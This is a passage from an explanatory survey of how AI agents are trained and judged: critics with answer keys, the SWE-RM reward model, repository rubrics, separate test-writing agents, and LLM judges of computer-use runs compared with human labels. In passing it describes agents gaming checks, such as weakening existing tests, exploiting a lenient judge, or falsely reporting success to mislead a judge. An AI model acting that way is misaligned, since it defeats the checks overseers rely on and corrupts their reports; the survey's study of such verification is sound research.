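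Another experiment supports this. The critic, presumably still with the answer key, watched untrained agents during the test tasks and replaced every action it considered a mistake. The three smaller agents then succeeded in 67% to 78% of the τ²-bench tasks and about 80% of the WebShop tasks. The critic model, Gemma 4 31B, succeeded in 65.1% and 53.1% when it worked alone without the key. The key is the obvious reason it could guide weaker agents to better results than its own.

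Judges of written text seem to depend on reference answers too. In *RAVEL* (2026), an LLM judge of complete pieces of writing agreed with human preferences 92% of the time. Agreement fell to 72% without the rubric and to 56% without the reference text.

### The people behind the answer key

People had done much of the work of producing this information years earlier. The airline and retail tasks come from the original τ-bench, whose developers designed the databases and tools by hand, used a language model to help fill the databases, and wrote and checked the customer scenarios themselves. For *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022), crowd workers looked at products and wrote 12,087 requests that those products would satisfy. A program extracted candidate product features from titles and descriptions, and the researchers removed the meaningless ones.

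In the booking example, a person would have decided that the customer had two bags and that a correct booking included them. The critic identified where the agent departed from that decision and described the difference, so part of the judgement in its critique came from whoever wrote the scenario. But CAFT used only about 100 training tasks in each environment, and the critic turned their answer keys into step-by-step feedback on some 1,600 attempts per agent. A person giving the same feedback would have had to read every attempt.

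The critic can also pass on people's mistakes. Princeton University's page *Benchmark* describes a cleaned version of the original τ-bench airline tasks that keeps only 26 of the 50. The rest had problems such as wrong passenger details in the answer key, vague descriptions, or reference actions that the airline's own policy forbids. If the answer key includes cancelling a non-cancellable flight, a critic that trusts it will fluently explain why the agent's correct refusal was a mistake. Zeng and colleagues used the later τ²-bench and don't discuss how many such errors remain in it.

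Even when the reference answers are correct, a critic can give poor feedback by revealing too much of them. *Better than Your Teacher* (Choudhury and Sodhi, 2024), an earlier study in which a model with hidden information corrected an agent's actions, tested this on the household chores of ALFWorld. It compared five versions of the critic's instructions, each allowing freer use of the hidden information. After one round of training, agents succeeded 73.1% of the time with the most restrictive version, 91% with the middle one and 5.2% with the most permissive. An agent can learn from a general hint such as "kettles are often on the stove", but it can't learn to know where a particular kettle is without seeing it. CAFT's instructions for WebShop therefore tell the critic to justify its comments using only what the agent could see on the screen.

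### When the agent is its own critic

Gemma 4 31B was also the fourth agent, so in two of the eight comparisons the same model made the mistakes and criticized them. Its success rate rose from 65.1% to 69.4% on τ²-bench and from 53.1% to 61.0% on WebShop. Action distillation from the same self-annotations reached 66.7% and 59.6%, so the critiques added only 2.7 and 1.4 percentage points.

Choudhury and Sodhi had found a larger effect in ALFWorld. A small Llama model improved from 65.7% to 91.8% in two rounds when corrected by a copy of itself that had access to the objects' locations. It scored as high with GPT-4o as its teacher. Evidently, a critic that has the answers doesn't always need to be a stronger model.

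Zeng and colleagues never tested Gemma as its own critic without the privileged information, so their results don't show that a model can improve by reflection alone. The gains also may not accumulate. After a second round of self-critique, Gemma's τ²-bench score fell back to 65.4%, almost where it started, and its WebShop score rose by only one more point.

### Can models write the answer key?

Models can already write the answer key for some tasks. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.1 8B explored a set of tools and then wrote its own tasks, each with a checking program, a sample solution and three examples of failure. A task was usable only if the program accepted the solution and rejected the failures. Training on these tasks raised the model's average success rate in four environments from 12.0% to 23.5%. Most of the gain came from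 web browsing and calculation. In the two customer-service environments, the rate rose only from 8.9% to 13.0% (retail) and from 2.5% to 4.2% (airline).

Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) did this on a much larger scale at Apple in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 64 simulated apps, their databases, and 458,752 tasks with checkers and reference solutions. People chose the eight app categories. Agents trained on successful attempts at these tasks beat agents trained on an earlier large dataset by 30.5 points on average across three outside benchmarks.

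So models can produce reference answers that are good enough to train on. But the Apple tasks have unambiguous instructions and no customer to talk to, so they lack much of what makes τ²-bench hard. Running the solution through the checker shows only that the solution and the checker agree. If one model writes both and wrongly assumes that "my last order" means the last one delivered, the task passes the filter with the mistake in it. Neither study gave its reference answers to a critic that writes explanations, so nobody has yet shown that CAFT works as well with reference answers written by a model.

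People and programs can also share the work of making tasks with known solutions. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this for the telecom part of *τ²-Bench*, which CAFT did not use. They prepared 15 groups of small faults, such as a phone left in airplane mode, with a repair and a check for each fault. A program combined these into 2,285 tasks. Models drafted much of the surrounding material, and the researchers corrected it by hand.

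Models have more trouble deciding what makes an answer good. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of written answers in which the worse one often looks better, along with criteria that experts wrote for each question. LLM judges were 27 points more accurate at picking the better answer with these criteria than with their own. They could apply the experts' criteria well, so their errors came mainly from their choice of criteria.

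Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) nearly closed this gap in *Support Vector Rubrics*. On the same pairs, their judge was right 59.0% of the time with criteria it wrote itself, 83.1% with the experts' criteria, and 82.8% with criteria that a model had extracted from 36,591 earlier comparisons by identifying what separated the preferred answer from the other. Nobody had to write the extracted criteria, but they still depended on human judgement because the comparisons came from HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences.

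Results for agents are more encouraging. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter agent wrote criteria for each part of its task, and its scores against them served as rewards. It averaged 72.3% success, compared with 73.1% when Kimi, a much larger model, wrote and applied the criteria. Training the agent to write criteria that separated successful attempts from failed ones raised the average to 74.8%, but that training still required a trustworthy check of which attempts had succeeded.

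## SWE-RM: a learned score beside unit tests

CAFT's critic needed an answer key for every task. The closest equivalent for a bug fix is the project's test suite, and developers often use its result as the only reward.

This works only if somebody has written suitable tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reports that the tests that come with real bug reports are often too specific, and some have nothing to do with the issue, so they can reject correct patches. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified partly to avoid this. In early 2026, however, it audited 27.6% of the benchmark, concentrating on tasks that models often failed. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions.

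Even good tests usually reduce an attempt to a pass or a fail. When agents in *SWE-Master* (2026) earned nothing for partial progress, their average reward fell and training eventually collapsed. *SWE-Master* stabilized training by automatically submitting unfinished patches and adjusting the reward according to why each attempt stopped. A pass-or-fail result also can't rank two attempts that both pass or both fail.

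*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) adds a second source of reward, a model that reads an attempt and estimates the probability that it solved the task. The paper is from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba's Qwen team, and appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

### How SWE-RM scores an attempt

The researchers collected training data by having Claude Sonnet 4 and two versions of Qwen3-Coder attempt tasks from four public collections of software problems. They recorded more than 400,000 attempts and kept about 100,000, with two successes for every failure. The labels came from test results, not human judgment. The paper mentions only the tests that fail because of the original bug. If the researchers used no others, a patch that fixed "1h30m" but broke the error for "5x" would count as a success.

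SWE-RM reads the issue, every command with its output, and the final patch. It then answers YES or NO to the question of whether the agent solved the problem. The score is

s = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

For example, if the model gives YES a probability of 0.72 and NO 0.18, the score is 0.8. SWE-RM does not run code, but the record includes the results of whatever the agent ran.

### Choosing a patch and training an agent

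A developer can use such a score to choose among an agent's many finished attempts at a task and submit the highest-scoring patch. The developer can also use the score as a reward in training.

The first table is about choosing. For each task in SWE-bench Verified, the verifier picked one of 32 attempts.

| Method of choosing | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
|---|---|---|
| None (a single attempt) | 51.6% | 67.0% |
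| Agentless, model-written tests | 52.6% | 65.0% |
| DeepSWE, model-written tests | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| SWE-Gym, learned score | 51.2% | 65.4% |
| DeepSWE, learned score | 53.2% | 66.2% |
| SWE-RM | 62.0% | 74.6% |

Choosing patches with the older verifiers was hardly better than making a single attempt. Much of SWE-RM's lead probably comes from its ability to read records of up to 256,000 tokens. When the researchers limited it to 32,000 tokens, as in some earlier verifiers, it could score only 12.5% of the attempts. The patches it chose then solved 67.4% of the tasks, compared with 74.4% at full length (both figures are apparently for Qwen3-Coder-Max).

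Developers had commonly judged verifiers by how well they choose among several attempts. Shum and colleagues found that this can be misleading when the verifier is used as a reward. Two of their early verifiers, A and B, were almost equally good at choosing, with gains of 4.7 and 4.5 points over a single attempt. But when they were used as rewards, the agent trained with A improved steadily, while training with B became unstable and collapsed.

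Choosing depends only on which attempt at a task gets the highest score, but training uses all the scores. The researchers therefore measured two further properties:

- **AUC** (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen successful attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. It was 0.764 for A and 0.669 for B, according to Shum and colleagues.
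- **Calibration error** measures how far the scores are from the actual success rates. The researchers sorted the attempts into ten groups by score and averaged the gap between mean score and success rate, giving larger groups more weight. The error was 0.077 for A and 0.210 for B.

Calibration can matter even when two critics rank every attempt in the same order. Suppose critics C and D score four patches for the duration bug. The numbers are invented, and each advantage is the score minus that critic's average.

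| Patch | Success rate of similar patches | C's score | C's advantage | D's score | D's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.40 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.20 | -0.20 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 10% | 0.10 | -0.30 | 0.30 | -0.45 |

Both critics choose patch 1, and they have the same AUC because it depends only on the order of the scores. But D is badly calibrated, since it gives a score of 0.85 to patches that succeed 20% of the time. An agent would learn to write more patches like the third one if trained with D, and fewer if trained with C.

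Not all miscalibration does this kind of damage. If a critic halved all of C's scores, its advantages would also halve. Shum and colleagues divide advantages by the group's standard deviation in training, which would make the two critics' advantages identical. Their mathematical argument for calibration omits this step because it uses raw scores as rewards. AUC is an imperfect guide too, because they calculated it over attempts at all 500 tasks together. A critic that recognized easy tasks, but couldn't tell good and bad attempts at the same task apart, would have a respectable AUC but wouldn't help the agent learn.

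The comparison of A and B also can't separate the effects of the two properties, since A was better on both. The researchers trained each verifier on 20,000 attempts, but A's were more varied and included a larger share of successes. With more training data, calibration error fell from 0.481 for a verifier trained on 500 attempts to 0.067 for one trained on 100,000.

### Training with tests, scores or both

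For training, Shum and colleagues added SWE-RM's score s to the test result:

- 1 + s if the patch passes the tests
- s if it fails them
- s - 0.5 if the agent doesn't finish

Since s lies between 0 and 1, a passing patch never earns less than a failing one. The score mainly ranks attempts with the same test result, so the agent can learn from groups in which every attempt fails. If four failed patches score 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, their advantages after division by the standard deviation are 1.73 for the first and -0.58 for each of the others. GRPO gives the same advantages to one success and three failures, so training reinforces the highest-scoring failure as strongly as it would a real success. This helps only if the critic has given the highest score to a promising attempt.

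The researchers trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on each kind of reward and tested it with one attempt per task.

| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 51.8% | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| SWE-RM's score only | – | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Both | 54.8% | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
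| Score from a poorly calibrated model | – | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

For SWE-bench Verified, the paper shows the two missing results only as curves. The agent trained on the score alone improved faster at first than the one trained on tests alone, but its progress weakened later. The agent trained on both did best on all five benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, it solved only about 15 more of the 500 tasks than the agent trained on tests alone, and the paper gives no error margins.

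The score alone did about as well as the tests alone on the other four benchmarks. The experiment doesn't show whether developers could train agents on tasks without tests, however. The agent's training tasks came from two of the collections that had supplied SWE-RM's own training data, so SWE-RM may have been scoring attempts at familiar tasks. SWE-RM had also learned from test results which attempts count as successful, and its positive examples probably include patches that pass the tests but that maintainers would refuse to merge.

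Ranking attempts with the same test result may not require a separately trained reward model. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents Behavioral Self-Rewarding, a method in which the agent's own model compares the debugging behaviour in pairs of such attempts. The preferred attempts earn an extra reward that is too small to lift a failure above a success. The method improved two Qwen3 agents, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Live.

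### Criteria written by an agent that reads the repository

SWE-RM outputs a score with no explanation. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of written criteria instead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first explores the repository for up to 30 turns, without access to the hidden tests or the reference fix. It then writes about 20 criteria, each weighted from 1 to 3. They cover which parts of the code the patch should change, what the issue requires, how the code should behave when it runs, and whether the patch avoids cheating, such as weakening existing tests.

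GPT-5 reads each patch and decides which criteria it meets, without running any code. The score is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria. For the duration bug, a short rubric might give a weight of 3 to "handles every unit in the string", 3 to "keeps the error for unknown units" and 2 to "changes only `parse_duration`". The patch that broke "5x" would score 5/8, or 0.625.

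The next table compares ways of choosing from 16 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified.

| Method of choosing | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Tests written by Claude | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5's overall verdict on the patch | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric written by Claude | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

Rubrics also cost less than model-written tests, at about $0.29 per task compared with $0.52. When Claude wrote the criteria from the issue alone, without reading the repository, results fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B and 1.4 points for Qwen3-Coder.

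Sometimes a rubric finds a fault that the tests miss. In one task, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed when a user saved a figure with a small inset plot. An agent's patch stopped the crash by reporting the inset's size as zero, and it passed the hidden tests. But Matplotlib would then ignore the inset when cropping the saved figure. The patch failed rubric criteria that required the inset to keep its position and size.

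Other criteria are too strict. One criterion, for the web framework Django, allowed changes only between lines 1218 and 1230 of a file. Under Claude's rubrics, even the human-written reference fixes averaged only 0.82. To see how often the strictness was justified, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 examine cases where a patch passed the tests but failed a criterion. It classified 54% of these failures as useful, for example because they pointed to a missed root cause, and 46% as unhelpful. However, GPT-5 had also graded the patches, and no person checked its classifications.

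The paper used rubrics only to choose patches and left training to future work. Verifier B shows why a critic that chooses patches well may not work as a reward.

### Tests written by a separate agent

Model-written tests were the weakest method of choosing in that table apart from chance, but they have an advantage over rubrics and scores because running a test shows what the code does. Coding agents often write tests for their own patches, and the same mistake can end up in both, as with model-written answer keys. For example, if an agent never thinks of invalid strings while fixing `parse_duration`, its patch returns 0 for "5x", and its test passes because it covers only valid strings.

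Suppose an agent overlooks a case like this 30% of the time. If a separate test-writer also overlooks it 30% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it in only 9% of cases (0.3 × 0.3). When one agent writes both the patch and the test from the same understanding of the issue, the figure can be as high as 30%. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ExecCritic*, therefore give the two jobs to separate agents:

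1. The test agent reads the issue and the original code, but never sees a patch, and writes a test.
2. A program runs the test on the original code and accepts it only if it fails there, as a test for an unfixed bug should.
3. The repair agent writes a patch without seeing the test.
4. The program runs the test on the patch. If it fails, the repair agent sees the output and can revise the patch up to five times, but it can't change the test.

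In one Django task, the patch was supposed to raise an error when an argument had the wrong type. It skipped the type check when the argument was an empty list, because Python treats an empty list as false. The test agent had written a test for that case, which failed, so the repair agent corrected the condition. But both agents start from the same Qwen3.5 model and read the same issue, so they can still misunderstand it in the same way.

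A test can also fail on the original code because it checks for the wrong behaviour. Tao and colleagues therefore count a test as successful only if it fails on the original code and passes after the reference fix. The untrained test agent wrote a successful test for 22.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Training it to imitate 5,000 test-writing attempts by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, raised this to 39.6%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 62.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 87.8% without special training.

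In reinforcement learning, a test earned a positive reward only if it met this standard. The size of the reward then depended on how well the test separated up to eight other patches whose correctness was known:

balanced accuracy = (share of correct patches that pass + share of incorrect patches that fail) / 2

For example, if all the correct patches pass and three of four incorrect ones fail, the balanced accuracy is 0.875. The reward was 1 for perfect accuracy, 0.5 for accuracy of at least 0.8 and 0.2 for anything lower, with a deduction for unusually long attempts.

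The researchers trained the repair agent separately and then tried it with tests from different sources. The figures are averages over three runs on SWE-bench Verified.

| Source of the test | Untrained repair agent | Trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained test agent | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained test agent | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| One of the benchmark's own tests | 69.4% | 77.6% |

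The repair agent did worse with poor tests than with no tests, probably because it changed correct patches to pass incorrect tests. The full system reached 72.6%, an improvement of 11.4 points, but 7.1 of those points came from training the repair agent and only 4.3 from the tests. The tests and revisions also used extra computing, and Tao and colleagues didn't compare them with using the same amount of computing for fresh attempts.

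*REAgent* (2026) reports that model-written tests can improve results even though, on average, between 23% and 46% of them were correct, depending on the setting. The low end of that range is close to the 22.2% of ExecCritic's untrained test agent, so the effect of imperfect tests must also depend on how a system uses them. ExecCritic relies heavily on a single test and submits the patch as soon as that test passes.

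Relying on a single test may also explain a weak result on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. Tests written by GPT-5.6 Sol raised its success rate there only from 61.6% to 62.3%, while one of the benchmark's tests raised it to 73.4%. SWE-bench Pro tasks average 14.4 tests for the requested change, compared with 3.0 in SWE-bench Verified, so a model-written test that focuses on one behaviour leaves more of the change unchecked.

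Passing the tests also doesn't guarantee a tidy patch. In a task from Sphinx, a documentation tool, the repair agent first edited the wrong parser. The test output showed a garbled parameter name, which led the agent to the right file. The final patch passed all the hidden tests but still contained the useless first edit. A rubric that limits which files to change could have caught that edit.

Once trained, ExecCritic's two agents need no human-written tests for a new bug, but their training needed such tests, along with reference fixes, to identify valid tests and correct patches. When Tao and colleagues trained the repair agent with feedback from model-written tests instead of the benchmark's official tests, the full system reached 70.9% rather than 72.6%. Even then, a patch could earn a high reward only if it also passed the official tests.

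## Automated judges of computer-use agents compared with human labels

Developers can test a coding agent's patch by running it, but much of what a computer-use agent does through the screen, mouse and keyboard leaves nothing to test. If a user asks it to compare delivery times at two shops, the only evidence is a recording of what the agent saw, did and reported. Someone has to review the recording to decide whether the agent did the job. Language models that can read screenshots increasingly do this work, and several studies from 2026 compare their judgments with human labels.

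### Why recordings are hard to judge

A recording of an agent's work can contain a hundred screenshots, and the one that reveals a mistake may be anywhere among them. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to look up how well an image-captioning model performs. The agent opened the right page, which reported an improvement of 2.8%, but told the user 6.2%. The answer looks plausible, and a judge can catch the mistake only by comparing it with the earlier screenshot of that page.

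It can also be unclear what counts as success. A user might ask for a restaurant table through one booking site and get it through another. Or the agent might find the right product and then meet a login page it has no password for. Rosset and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research and the company Browserbase, deal with such cases by asking for two judgements:

- **Outcome** is a yes-or-no verdict on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.
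- **Process** is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the agent worked, leaving out obstacles it couldn't control.

An agent that stops at the login page and reports the problem fails on outcome but gets full marks for process. An agent that puts an unrequested item in the user's shopping cart also fails on outcome, and it loses some marks for process.

### Building and revising the verifier

Two earlier judges, WebVoyager's and WebJudge, give a model a selection of screenshots and ask for a single verdict. Rosset and colleagues' Universal Verifier splits the work into smaller steps:

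1. A model writes a rubric from the task alone, so that it can't fit the criteria to what the agent happened to do.
2. It rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion and keeps the best few for each.
3. It scores the rubric twice, first from the agent's text and then with the screenshots. Where the two conflict, the screenshots decide.
4. It looks for side effects that the rubric didn't anticipate, and then gives the outcome verdict.

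A typical recording with 47 screenshots and three criteria takes 65 model calls.

The lead author revised the verifier over 32 experiments in three weeks, comparing each version with human labels. Agreement began near chance and ended far above it, and about half of the gain came from better rubrics. Early rubrics included requirements that were not part of the task. In one task, the agent had to find a concert in Nashville and then songs by the performers. The old rubric also required ticket information and web links, so the agent scored 5 out of 9 and failed. With the revised rubric, it scored 5 out of 6 and passed.

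Early versions of the verifier also penalized the same mistake several times. One agent had to find which member of two boy bands had the longest surname and then look up his net worth. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. The revised verifier deducts points for the wrong name but not for correctly looking up that person's net worth.

Rosset and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.6 write the verifier's instructions from scratch, using the same design principles as the human author. In about a day it got most of the way to the human author's result, but then it stopped improving. It mostly adjusted wording and thresholds to fix individual errors, whereas the human author had used errors to work out general rules, such as separating trivial faults from critical ones. When Claude started from the human author's finished instructions, it improved them slightly.

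### Cohen's kappa and the cost of false positives

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o - p_e) / (1 - p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept the same proportion of "yes" verdicts but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

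Suppose 10 of an agent's 100 runs succeed. A judge that rejects every run is right 90 times, but its kappa is 0. A second judge accepts 9 of the 10 successes and 9 of the 90 failures, so it is also right 90 times. The agreement expected by chance is 0.10 × 0.18 + 0.90 × 0.82 = 0.756, so the second judge's kappa is (0.90 − 0.756) / (1 − 0.756), or 0.59.

The second judge is clearly more useful, but 9 of the 18 runs it accepts are bad. If its verdict is the reward, half of the rewarded runs are bad, and that share can grow as the agent learns which bad runs the judge accepts.

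False positives do the most harm when the agent rarely succeeds, whether because it is weak or because the tasks are hard. If 50 of the 100 runs succeed, the same judge accepts 45 good runs and 5 bad ones, so only a tenth of the rewards go to bad runs. Rejecting a good run also does harm, because training then discourages correct work, but at a 10% success rate there are few good runs to reject.

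### How well the verifier agreed with people

Rosset and colleagues tested the judges on two sets of runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent. In-house experts labelled 140 runs, and annotators managed by Browserbase labelled another 106, with at least two people per run. The table shows the results for outcome.

| Judge | In-house: kappa | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | Browserbase: kappa | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
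|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebJudge | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| Universal Verifier | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

The Universal Verifier's kappa on process was 0.59 in-house and 0.43 on the Browserbase runs. The older judges' use of older models doesn't explain most of their gap with the Universal Verifier on outcome. Switching them to GPT-5.2, the Universal Verifier's model, raised WebVoyager's in-house kappa from 0.31 to 0.43 but lowered WebJudge's from 0.44 to 0.33. On the Browserbase runs, the switch raised WebVoyager's kappa to 0.36 and WebJudge's to 0.31, both still well below the Universal Verifier's 0.58.

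The Browserbase runs are the fairer test because the in-house labels had guided the revisions. Accepting 8% of failures instead of 1% also makes a large difference when most runs fail. If an agent succeeds in 10 of 100 runs, a judge would accept about 7 successful runs and 1 failed one at the in-house rates, but about 7 of each at the Browserbase rates.

According to the paper, the verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. This seems right for process, since the kappa between two annotators was 0.36 to 0.45, depending on how they recorded their judgement. It is less clear for outcome. Two annotators working independently had a kappa of 0.57, close to the verifier's 0.58, but the 0.58 is based on labels the annotators gave after reading the verifier's verdict and reasons. Against their earlier labels, the verifier's kappa was only 0.39, and it rejected 62% of the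 runs they had counted as successes. Raw agreement was about 79% in both cases, but the verifier accepted so few runs that more of its agreement could be due to chance.

After reading the verifier's reasons, annotators changed 34 outcome verdicts, 31 of them from success to failure. Some of these changes were clearly corrections. In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set the right filters but picked a car even though a cheaper one was visible in the results. The annotator had trusted the agent's careful method and missed the error. But annotators may sometimes have just deferred to a confident explanation, and the experiment can't distinguish deference from correction.

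Rosset and colleagues also checked human experts' labels from AgentRewardBench, an earlier collection of 1,302 web-agent runs. One of their own experts re-examined 30 finished runs labelled as successes and considered 8 of them failures. Some of the disagreement may come from stricter standards. In the paper's example, the agent had to find an item pictured with "a desktop screenshot" and chose one with a screenshot from a phone.

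Lenient judging also affects published results. A GPT-5 agent had a success rate of 90.6% on WebVoyager according to the benchmark's judge, but 71.0% according to the Universal Verifier.

### Reading the application's state

For some tasks, a program can check the result without looking at screenshots. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write such programs for 33 desktop applications. The programs read spreadsheet cells, browser databases, saved files and similar data. Across 120 finished runs, the programs' verdicts matched those of human annotators on 113, while an LLM judge's verdicts matched on 95.

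The LLM judge had the same checklist as the programs and could request more screenshots. The gap was smaller on individual checklist items (97.3% agreement against 92.2%), but a task has about seven items, and one error can change the verdict. Many of the mistakes the judge missed are tiny on screen. For example, an agent might type two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells. In a terminal, the decisive output may have scrolled out of view.

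The programs had bugs too. Wei and colleagues ran 450 fairly easy tasks and compared the programs' verdicts with an LLM evaluator's. The two verdicts differed on 159 tasks, and the program was at fault in 76 of these. An automated procedure repaired 68 of the 76, and the programs' agreement with people on the 120 runs rose from 85.2% to 94.1%. An LLM judge can therefore help debug a program that ends up more accurate than the judge.

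The comparison favours programs somewhat, because the benchmark includes only tasks that a program can check completely. The researchers left out 17 tasks that needed visual judgement, such as whether an arrow in a diagram connects two boxes. A program also needs access to the application's data, which outsiders can't get from an ordinary shopping website.

### Cases that divide the annotators

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges of runs on the web, Windows, Linux and Android. Three annotators independently labelled each of 1,128 runs and agreed unanimously on 75% of them. Senior reviewers discussed the other 282. The process removed 109 unsuitable runs and left 1,019 with a final label. A further review of difficult runs still found 18 wrong labels. The work took about 800 hours.

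Each judge was given the task, the agent's written reasoning and actions, and the last five screenshots. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate, at 89.7%. It accepted 91.1% of the successful runs and 11.1% of the failed ones, almost the same rates as the judge in the example above. If an agent succeeded in one run out of ten, about half of the runs it accepted would be failures.

The researchers also made a harder set of 284 runs, mostly ones on which the annotators had disagreed. On this set, Claude's accuracy fell to 69.7% and the average judge's to 52%. Since 70% of these runs are failures, a judge that rejected every run would be as accurate as Claude. A single person might not do much better, given the annotators' disagreements. The final labels came from longer discussion, which none of the judges had.

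Judges' wrong acceptances of failures outnumbered their wrong rejections of successes by three to one overall, and by about two to one for the strongest judges. Judges relied heavily on the agent's own account. Removing the agent's reasoning and actions changed 22.7% of the verdicts, while changing which screenshots the judge saw changed only 5% to 7%, about as many as running the same judge again with some randomness. An agent that wrongly reports success can therefore mislead a judge even when the screenshots contradict it. But accuracy fell by 7.2 points on average without the agent's text, so checking the agent's claims against selected screenshots, as the Universal Verifier does, seems a better remedy than ignoring those claims.

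A majority vote of the best three judges was only about one point more accurate than the best judge alone, because the three tended to make the same mistakes.

Good judges are also expensive to use in training. Sun and colleagues estimate that a modest reinforcement learning run would need 51,200 verdicts, which would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8 and about $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B, a much smaller judge they trained. OS-Shepherd-9B was 86.1% accurate on the full set and 60.2% on the hard set. Its training data came from runs on which several strong judges agreed, so it needed no new human labels. Requiring agreement removes many errors, but not those that the strong judges share.

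### Judging each step

An overall verdict doesn't show where a run went wrong. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore divided 305 long tasks into 2,814 subgoals and had people label every step of an agent's run. The annotators recorded which subgoal the step was aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress, and whether it completed the subgoal. Each task took an annotator 5 to 20 hours, and the collection has 67,264 labels.

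The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1. An F1 score combines the share of a judge's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true "yes" cases it finds. Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent one for "no", so a rare answer counts as much as a common one. The table compares the best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, with a second person who labelled the same steps independently.

| Question about each step | Second person | GPT-5.6 Sol |
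|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is it aimed at? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The judge could identify the agent's goal and when the agent had finished a subgoal, but it often failed to identify infeasible subgoals. People marked subgoals as infeasible in 15.3% of cases, compared with 5.1% for the judge. Reasoning made the judge less likely to mark subgoals as infeasible, as it did so in 9.7% of cases with reasoning turned off.

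Wang and colleagues suspect that feasibility and progress are partly matters of opinion. For instance, a menu option that seems to be missing may be in an unopened submenu. But two people agreed on both questions with kappas of 0.85 and 0.87, so ambiguity can't explain most of the gap. In training, a judge with this weakness could penalize an agent for correctly giving up on an impossible task.

The judge may already be good enough to assign partial credit. It was right about whether the agent had completed a subgoal in 94.1% of cases, compared with 95.6% for the second person. Judging all 305 tasks cost about $250.

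People agreed far more here than the Browserbase annotators did on process. One likely reason is that answering a concrete question about one subgoal is easier than scoring a whole run. These annotators also had more training, and the researchers had removed unclear tasks beforehand.

### Letting the judge use the application

The judges described so far assess agents that use software, while *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) applies automated judging to agents that write it. A computer-use agent tries out the finished website or game for up to 30 actions, and a judge then considers the recording together with the code.

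The human votes came from Arena, where users ask two anonymous models for the same website, try both results and vote for one. On 6,858 such votes, Gemini 3 Flash predicted the winner 65.6% of the time from the code alone, 67.6% with a screenshot added, and 69.1% with a recording as well, compared with 50% for guessing. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge, the recordings made no significant difference.

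Letting the judge try the application helped more with definite faults. The researchers collected 412 requirements for games from users' complaints, such as that the player must be able to stand on platforms, and people checked which ones worked. GPT-5.6 Sol recognized 63.0% of the broken requirements from the code alone and 71.1% when it could also play the game. It recognized about 91% to 92% of the working ones either way. Both kinds of judge still had difficulty finding broken requirements without a list.

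The feedback also led to more repairs. GPT-5.6 Luna had five attempts to fix each game and checked its own work after each attempt. It repaired 55.4% of the broken requirements when it checked only the code, and 75.5% when it also played the game. However, GPT-5.6 Sol decided which repairs had worked, and no person checked its judgments. Since Sol had missed more than a quarter of the broken requirements in the earlier test, both figures may be too high. The difference between them is more reliable, because playing the game still led to a higher repair rate when Sol judged the repairs from the code alone.

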